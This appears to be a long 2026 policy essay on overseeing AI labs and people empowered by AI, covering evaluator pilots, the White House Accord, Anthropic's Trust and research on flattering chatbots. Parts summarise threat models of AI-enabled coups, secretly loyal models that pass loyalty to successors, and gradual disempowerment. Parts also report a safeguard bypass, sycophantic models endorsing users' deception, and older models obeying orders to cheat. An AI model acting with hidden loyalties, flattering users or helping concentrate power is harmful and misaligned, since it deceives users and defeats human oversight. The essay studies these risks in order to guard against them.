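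Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) is unusually frank about the pilot's conditions. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. OpenAI also decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

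An employee can also talk to colleagues. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

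That may happen, and the pilots could still find serious faults in models, but they are much less likely to find faults in a person. An assessor can discover that a model deceives people by testing it, but she would need to read the messages or meet the employee to discover that the chief executive overruled somebody who had warned him about it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger thezvi makes the related point that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

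Staff also have a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

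### The White House Accord and state legislation

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. The companies agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee oversees these three layers. The Accord is voluntary, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

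The Accord's visible effects so far are modest. OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the Accord, though Altman had promised something stronger more than two weeks before the signing.

State legislators have proposed more formal arrangements. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) lists it among the transparency bills that Anthropic supported. A company would find it harder to put off an audit with a fixed date than a pilot it can design itself. But if a problem arises at a random time, the next annual audit would be six months away on average, and a laboratory may train several new models in a year.

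California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This would have made withdrawing a certificate a serious penalty. But it would also have weakened lawsuits as a penalty, and could have left injured people with less chance of compensation. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

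| Instrument | What it inspects | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models, and safeguards | METR | Published findings |
| OpenAI's pilots | Selected models, training and tests | Organisations that OpenAI chose | Published findings, after redaction |
| White House Accord | Whether a company's controls work | Company staff, an outside evaluator and a board committee | The company fixes the fault |
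| SB 813, as introduced | Whether a developer meets a certifier's standards | Private bodies with state approval | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI's conduct | A court | A court order or penalty |

All of these deal with companies. So do the more ambitious proposals, such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which concerns safety and security practices at leading AI companies. After a bad finding, the company may lose money or be embarrassed while the person who gave the order keeps his job and his AI agents. To hold him to account, an auditor would have to establish who gave which instruction, and somebody would need the power to take away his access.

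The immigration official and the investor fall outside nearly all of this. The Accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) and places no duty on a government office that uses them. The official is still subject to courts and inspectors, who may need to start asking for the instructions she gave the system as well as her signed decisions.

### Secrecy and speed

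Companies can reasonably keep some information from the public. A full account of how a laboratory speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and details of a weakness could help criminals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had redacted a lot from METR's November report, which made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to achieve it and make the risks worse.

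The redacted facts may be the ones outsiders most need. The report concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers have to trust METR, which had to trust that it had seen everything relevant.

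The companies' own interests make it hard to let them choose what to redact. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports.

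A better answer is to show everything to someone outside the company who can keep it confidential and has the power to act on it. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than showing it to nobody, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review. Another useful rule, in Apollo's terms, lets OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the gaps affect its conclusions.

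Speed is a more practical difficulty. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a general method of bypassing them. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly check the final version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

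Forbidding the release of a model until the evaluator has checked the final version would solve this, but it would also delay releases. The delay seems justified when an expert has just defeated the safeguards in an afternoon. The rule would work poorly if it applied to every small update, because evaluators would soon approve updates without checking them.

### Captured evaluators and powerful overseers

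Evaluators can come to depend on the companies they judge. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

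METR is in a better position. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free access to models, which it also uses for research and engineering. But it still depends on companies for access, and a company might withdraw that access after a harsh report. A levy on all developers, distributed by a separate body, would address evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Guaranteed access would probably need a law, because a company that can end an arrangement at will can threaten to do so.

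A law would have to give somebody power over the laboratories. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for a government agency, which he compares to the American regulator that inspects aircraft, that could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk. If the agency worked well, it would be a stronger check than any the companies have accepted voluntarily. But an official who can block any model can also favour a friend's company or demand that a model stop criticising the government. That official might also gain a say over more AI capability than the head of any one laboratory has.

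On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the head of American intelligence leads it and that the vice president and the treasury secretary are members. The force has no known power to block a model. If Congress created such a power, people like these might end up holding it, and the president can dismiss the intelligence head and the treasury secretary, but not the vice president.

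The risk is a reason to divide the work, much as tenured judges are safer with narrow powers. One body could inspect a laboratory but have no power to close it, while a court decided on sanctions after hearing the laboratory's reply. Neither would need to run the models for its own purposes. An inspector with thousands of agents reading other people's instructions is also an AI-empowered individual, so the inspectors' own use of AI should leave records too.

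## Legitimacy, security and competence when capability comes from AI

Even if an auditor finds that a laboratory head has broken no rule, people may still ask why he, rather than somebody else, directs thousands of AI agents. His right to direct them depends on how he got his power. How he uses that power may also depend on how easily he could lose it, and on whether he feels competent when much of his ability comes from the agents.

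### "I built it" and "I know best"

People who run AI companies can make two claims based on merit: that they built the systems and that they understand them best. Anthropic made the second claim when it described its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a share-sale filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

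Building something gives a person a reasonable claim to some of the proceeds, but it is less clear why it would give him authority over people who never agreed to buy the product. Building a dam doesn't entitle an engineer to govern the valley. AI developers also rely on thousands of employees and on text that millions of other people wrote.

Estlund objects that expertise does not make anyone boss, and AI adds a further difficulty for people who claim authority because they know best. If an official decides well because she has an excellent AI adviser, anyone else with the same adviser might decide equally well. Her ability is then a reason to put someone with that adviser in charge, but not a reason to choose her. She could reply, correctly, that some people use advice more wisely than others. But her claim then depends on her own judgement and character, which outsiders may find hard to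 distinguish from the quality of the AI.

The phrase in Anthropic's filing combines merit with trust, since a steward looks after something on behalf of others. The Seoul thesis linked a sense of being trusted with power to less cheating. But the co-founders were describing themselves, and nobody has measured how they see their own power.

### Who could authorise such power

The alternative to merit is authorisation by the people whom the power affects, or by someone acting for them.

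| Method | Who consents | How they can withdraw consent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters | The next election, or a recall vote | Many of the people affected live in other countries |
| Public appointment | An elected leader, often with legislators | Dismissal, within limits set by law | The appointee may serve the appointer |
| Licensing | Legislators, acting through a regulator | The regulator revokes the licence | The public permits the activity but does not choose the person |
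| Selection by lot | Everyone who accepted the draw | A new draw when the term ends | A randomly chosen person may be a poor executive |
| Trust or foundation | Usually its existing members | Its members, or anyone who can change its rules | The public has no vote |

An immigration official appointed by an elected government has some authorisation, but it probably doesn't cover everything she does with AI. The legislators who gave her office the power to open investigations may have assumed that its staff could open only a few hundred a year. If AI now lets her open 50,000, she has a good reason to ask them for authorisation again.

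Elections are a poor way to choose the head of an AI laboratory. Employees or customers could vote, but neither group is the public that would suffer from a dangerous model. Licensing is more practical. A regulator could attach conditions to the person as well as the company, as financial regulators do when they vet bank directors, but a licence would show only that the person is fit to do the work.

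Random selection works better for choosing a panel than for choosing a chief executive. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, 99 randomly selected citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. They could not change the law, and voters decided the matter in a referendum. A similar panel could help to choose an AI company's trustees, although whoever briefed the panel would have considerable influence over it.

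The private investor doesn't need to hold office, so no one has to appoint her. Other people consent to her power when they sign contracts with her, but that consent is worth less if her AI adviser understands the contracts far better than they do.

### Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation

Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have chosen the last method in the table. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

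| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Its own board |
| Company directors it can appoint and remove | Four of seven | All |
| Financial stake in the company | None | 26% |
| Power to stop a model's release | Indirect, through directors | Its safety committee can halt a release |

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) compares to the way a hospital's directors replace themselves. There should be five trustees, but Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, was only the fourth member when he joined in July 2026, according to Quartz. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, calls relying on so few people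 a gamble on their character.

The Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Those votes carry no claim on profits, and selling more shares to the public does not dilute them, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The founders cast them together, and if a majority cannot agree, the votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders.

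A right to appoint directors achieves little while a seat stays empty. Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board in April 2026, but one resigned in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found that the seat was still vacant on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break most ties. He could have broken a tie over whether to release a model, though presumably not one over his own dismissal.

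Stockholders can also withdraw their consent to the Trust. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of them could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. It called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that under the new structure the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the people the Trust oversees can withdraw its authority, but the people Anthropic's models affect cannot. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the Trust's rules were still undisclosed.

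The Trust still has an advantage, because its members gain nothing from a rushed release and so do not face the moral hazard of a director with shares. But they may watch less closely than someone with money at stake, since the research on chief executives found that a large shareholder on the board restrained pay. The company's leadership is also involved in choosing directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an exemption in stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She also chairs the board, and the chief executive is her brother.

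The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over its company, but most of its directors would be overseeing themselves. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page written by critics of the company. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees, so the two companies have drawn on the same small pool of overseers. In July, OpenAI named the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to its boards, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026).

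The Foundation's stake also gives it a reason to hesitate before stopping a release. If doing so took $100 billion off OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose $26 billion that it could have spent on charity. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own standards. The agreement gives the state, an outside party, some standing to object. Anthropic's Trust does not obviously have such an outside party. Stokel-Walker notes, however, that the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

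Neither body gives the public a vote, but both could make a chief executive feel that he holds power on somebody else's behalf. Experiments on elected leaders give some reason to think this feeling would restrain him. That evidence is indirect, because the leaders in the experiments owed their position to the people they could exploit, while a chief executive who helped design his own overseers may feel that they owe their positions to him.

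### Seizing power without helpers

All these arrangements depend on enough people enforcing them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask what happens if sufficiently advanced AI lets a leader seize a country without needing the soldiers and officials who could have refused to help.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could make AI systems secretly loyal to one person, and those systems might pass the loyalty on to successors they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to the best systems for designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The head of a laboratory might direct more skilled labour than a government does without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

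Their proposed safeguards try to recreate the need for cooperation:

- Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, even when a senior executive asks.
- Independent teams would examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties.
- Security controls would stop even the most senior staff from using a version without safeguards.
- Several institutions would have access to the strongest capabilities.
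- Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup.

Davidson and colleagues think leaders have a reason to accept such limits early, while nobody knows who would be in a position to seize power. At that stage, almost everyone has more to fear from someone else's coup than to gain from their own. This argument weakens as one company or government gains a lead.

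One objection is that the danger is remote, because the head of an AI laboratory with a million brilliant agents would still depend on people to run the power stations, and the police could arrest him. A sitting president already commands the police and needs AI only to replace those who would disobey, so the threat from governments may arrive sooner than the threat from companies. How soon depends on progress in robotics and military AI, which nobody can forecast well.

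Sharing capabilities carries a more immediate risk, because each additional institution that has them gives criminals another place to steal them from. Giving access to a legislature and a few independent evaluators is safer than giving it to everyone, but even that requires judging which risk is worse.

It would be easy to train an AI to refuse a coup if coups came with labels.

Suppose a supreme court orders the police to remove a president who says the judges are the ones seizing power. An AI system that refuses to help either side still affects the outcome, and the company that wrote its rules gains some influence over the police.

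Anthropic tried to write such rules in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, the models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. They should consider whether the power was gained fairly, whether it remains subject to meaningful checks, and whether its holder is acting openly. These criteria are sensible, but writing them down doesn't show that models will follow them, and the older models that Köbis and colleagues tested mostly obeyed orders to cheat.

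Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without anyone planning a coup. Governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes, labour and military service. If AI supplied these, that pressure could fade through many ordinary decisions, none of which would look like a coup to a model trained to refuse to help with one.

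Both works are arguments about systems that do not yet exist. Their historical reasoning is better supported, because dictators do fall when their officers turn against them.

### Rivals and runaway leaders

While several AI developers are closely matched, each may feel insecure because it fears falling behind. If one gets far enough ahead, its leader may become too secure, since removing them could be very hard.

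Suppose releasing a model first is worth 100 to a company, and further testing would reduce its chance of being first by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 10. The testing would also cut the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 2%. If an accident would cost the company 200, testing reduces its expected loss from accidents by only 6, so it skips the tests. If the same accident would cost everybody else 2,000, skipping the tests raises the public's expected loss by 60. This is moral hazard, and rivalry makes it worse. If all the rivals did the same tests, the loss of 10 would disappear and each company would gain by testing.

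Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached a similar conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*, which presents a mathematical model of teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. More teams, greater hostility between them and better information about one another's progress could each increase the danger, so transparency does not necessarily make a race safer.

Companies have made statements that fit this reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's 2026 filing as showing that the company will admit embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its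 rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research.

Chief executives have also sometimes resisted the pressure. In September 2026, Altman said it would be inappropriate for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year, given growing concern about safety, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) renunță la listarea la bursă în 2026* (2026). On the same day, Amodei proposed slowing the development of the most capable models, but warned that too much delay could give authoritarian states the lead. Postponing a share sale sets a company back less in the race than postponing a model, so Altman's decision is only modest evidence of restraint. Amodei's warning may be correct, but a leader who wanted an excuse to hurry could give the same warning.

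The experiments on insecure leaders apply to this only by inference. Most of them threatened a leader with replacement by a subordinate, whereas a laboratory head fears another company. In Maner and Mead's experiments, the sabotage stopped when the leader's group faced a rival group. Competition between laboratories might therefore lead their heads to treat gifted researchers better but be more careless with everyone else's safety, though no experiment has tested both effects.

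A decisive lead would remove the reason to skip tests, because a company two years ahead loses little by waiting three months. It would also leave customers without an alternative and take away much of the government's bargaining power. Kim, Shin and Lee found more dishonesty among the powerful when power was stable, but their participants had far less security than such a company would.

Olson's secure ruler offers a more hopeful precedent, but his restraint depends on his subjects being productive. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a state funded by AI labour to one funded by oil, whose rulers have less reason to invest in their people. A ruler whose revenue came from data centres might feel secure and still neglect everyone who didn't work in them.

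A developer is probably in the safest position when its rivals have agreed to the same tests and an outside body can remove its leader for misconduct. The agreement would let the leader be careful without losing to rivals, and the possibility of removal would keep him accountable.

### Borrowed ability and self-knowledge

AI could make a person feel more competent because she gets more done, or less competent because she knows the AI did the work. Fast and Chen's experiments linked feeling incompetent in a powerful role to aggression, so the second effect could make powerful people more aggressive.

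Most of the recent evidence points towards overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logical-reasoning problems from an American law-school admission test using ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than people in earlier research who worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar results. Because the comparison scores came from earlier research, the size of the improvement is less certain than the overestimate.

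Experienced professionals make the same kind of mistake. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 software developers were doing on projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. That is a reason to be cautious about the Anthropic staff who said they had become 12 times as productive.

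In four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people expected to be judged as lazier and less competent for using AI at work, and that observers did judge AI users this way. An official who relies heavily on AI could feel very capable but sense that colleagues do not respect her. This resembles the combination of power and low status that was associated with demeaning choices in the experiment by Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, although nobody has tested it with AI users.

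Flattery may push self-assessment further from the truth. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason not to fix the problem.

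In three experiments with 3,285 participants, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that brief political conversations with flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views. The conversations also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence. Chatbots that disagreed with users made them less certain, but users enjoyed these chatbots less and considered them biased.

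None of these participants held much power over anyone, so we can only infer how the findings apply to someone empowered by AI. A flattering adviser might make an insecure boss less aggressive, as praise did in Fast and Chen's experiments, but it might also make him less likely to apologise or notice a mistake. An AI adviser can keep flattering him long after human subordinates would tire of it, and he can replace it if it stops.

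A better check would be to record his forecasts before and after he consults the system and compare both sets with what happens, ideally with someone else doing the scoring. He would learn how much of his success came from the AI and whether he was adding anything to it.

### Which safeguards could be conferred

"Conferred" here means that somebody could give the individual the safeguard or impose it on him. The evidence ratings concern the safeguard's effect on how powerful people behave, and none of the experiments behind the ratings tested people whose power came from AI.

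| Safeguard | What it requires | Can it be conferred on an AI-empowered individual? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by those affected | A defined group that can choose him and change its mind | Yes for an official, only indirectly for a laboratory head, hardly at all for a private investor | Suggestive: elected leaders took less in small experiments |
| Oversight by a trust or foundation | Overseers whom he did not choose, with seats filled and rules published | Yes for a laboratory head, if he cannot undo it | Weak: two recent cases and one failed dismissal |
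| Having to justify decisions | Stored instructions, a competent judge and a sanction | Yes for an official or a laboratory head, and for an investor's dealings with others | Moderate: several experiments, mostly about money |
| Security from everything except removal for misconduct | An independent body that can cut off his access to AI | Yes, if the body controls the access | Mostly theory, with mixed experiments on security |
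| Divided control over AI systems | Several holders, and technical limits that no executive can override | Yes, but probably only before he has a decisive lead | Argument, supported by the history of coups |
| AI that refuses illegitimate orders | Training rules, and outsiders who test them | Yes, although the developer gains influence | Weak: human agents refused far more often than older models |
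| Shared testing rules among rivals | An agreement that outsiders can verify and enforce | Not on one person alone | Theory and companies' own statements |
| Honest feedback on competence | Scored forecasts and advisers who do not flatter | Yes, but he can ignore it | Good evidence that flattery misleads users, none on whether feedback restrains the powerful |
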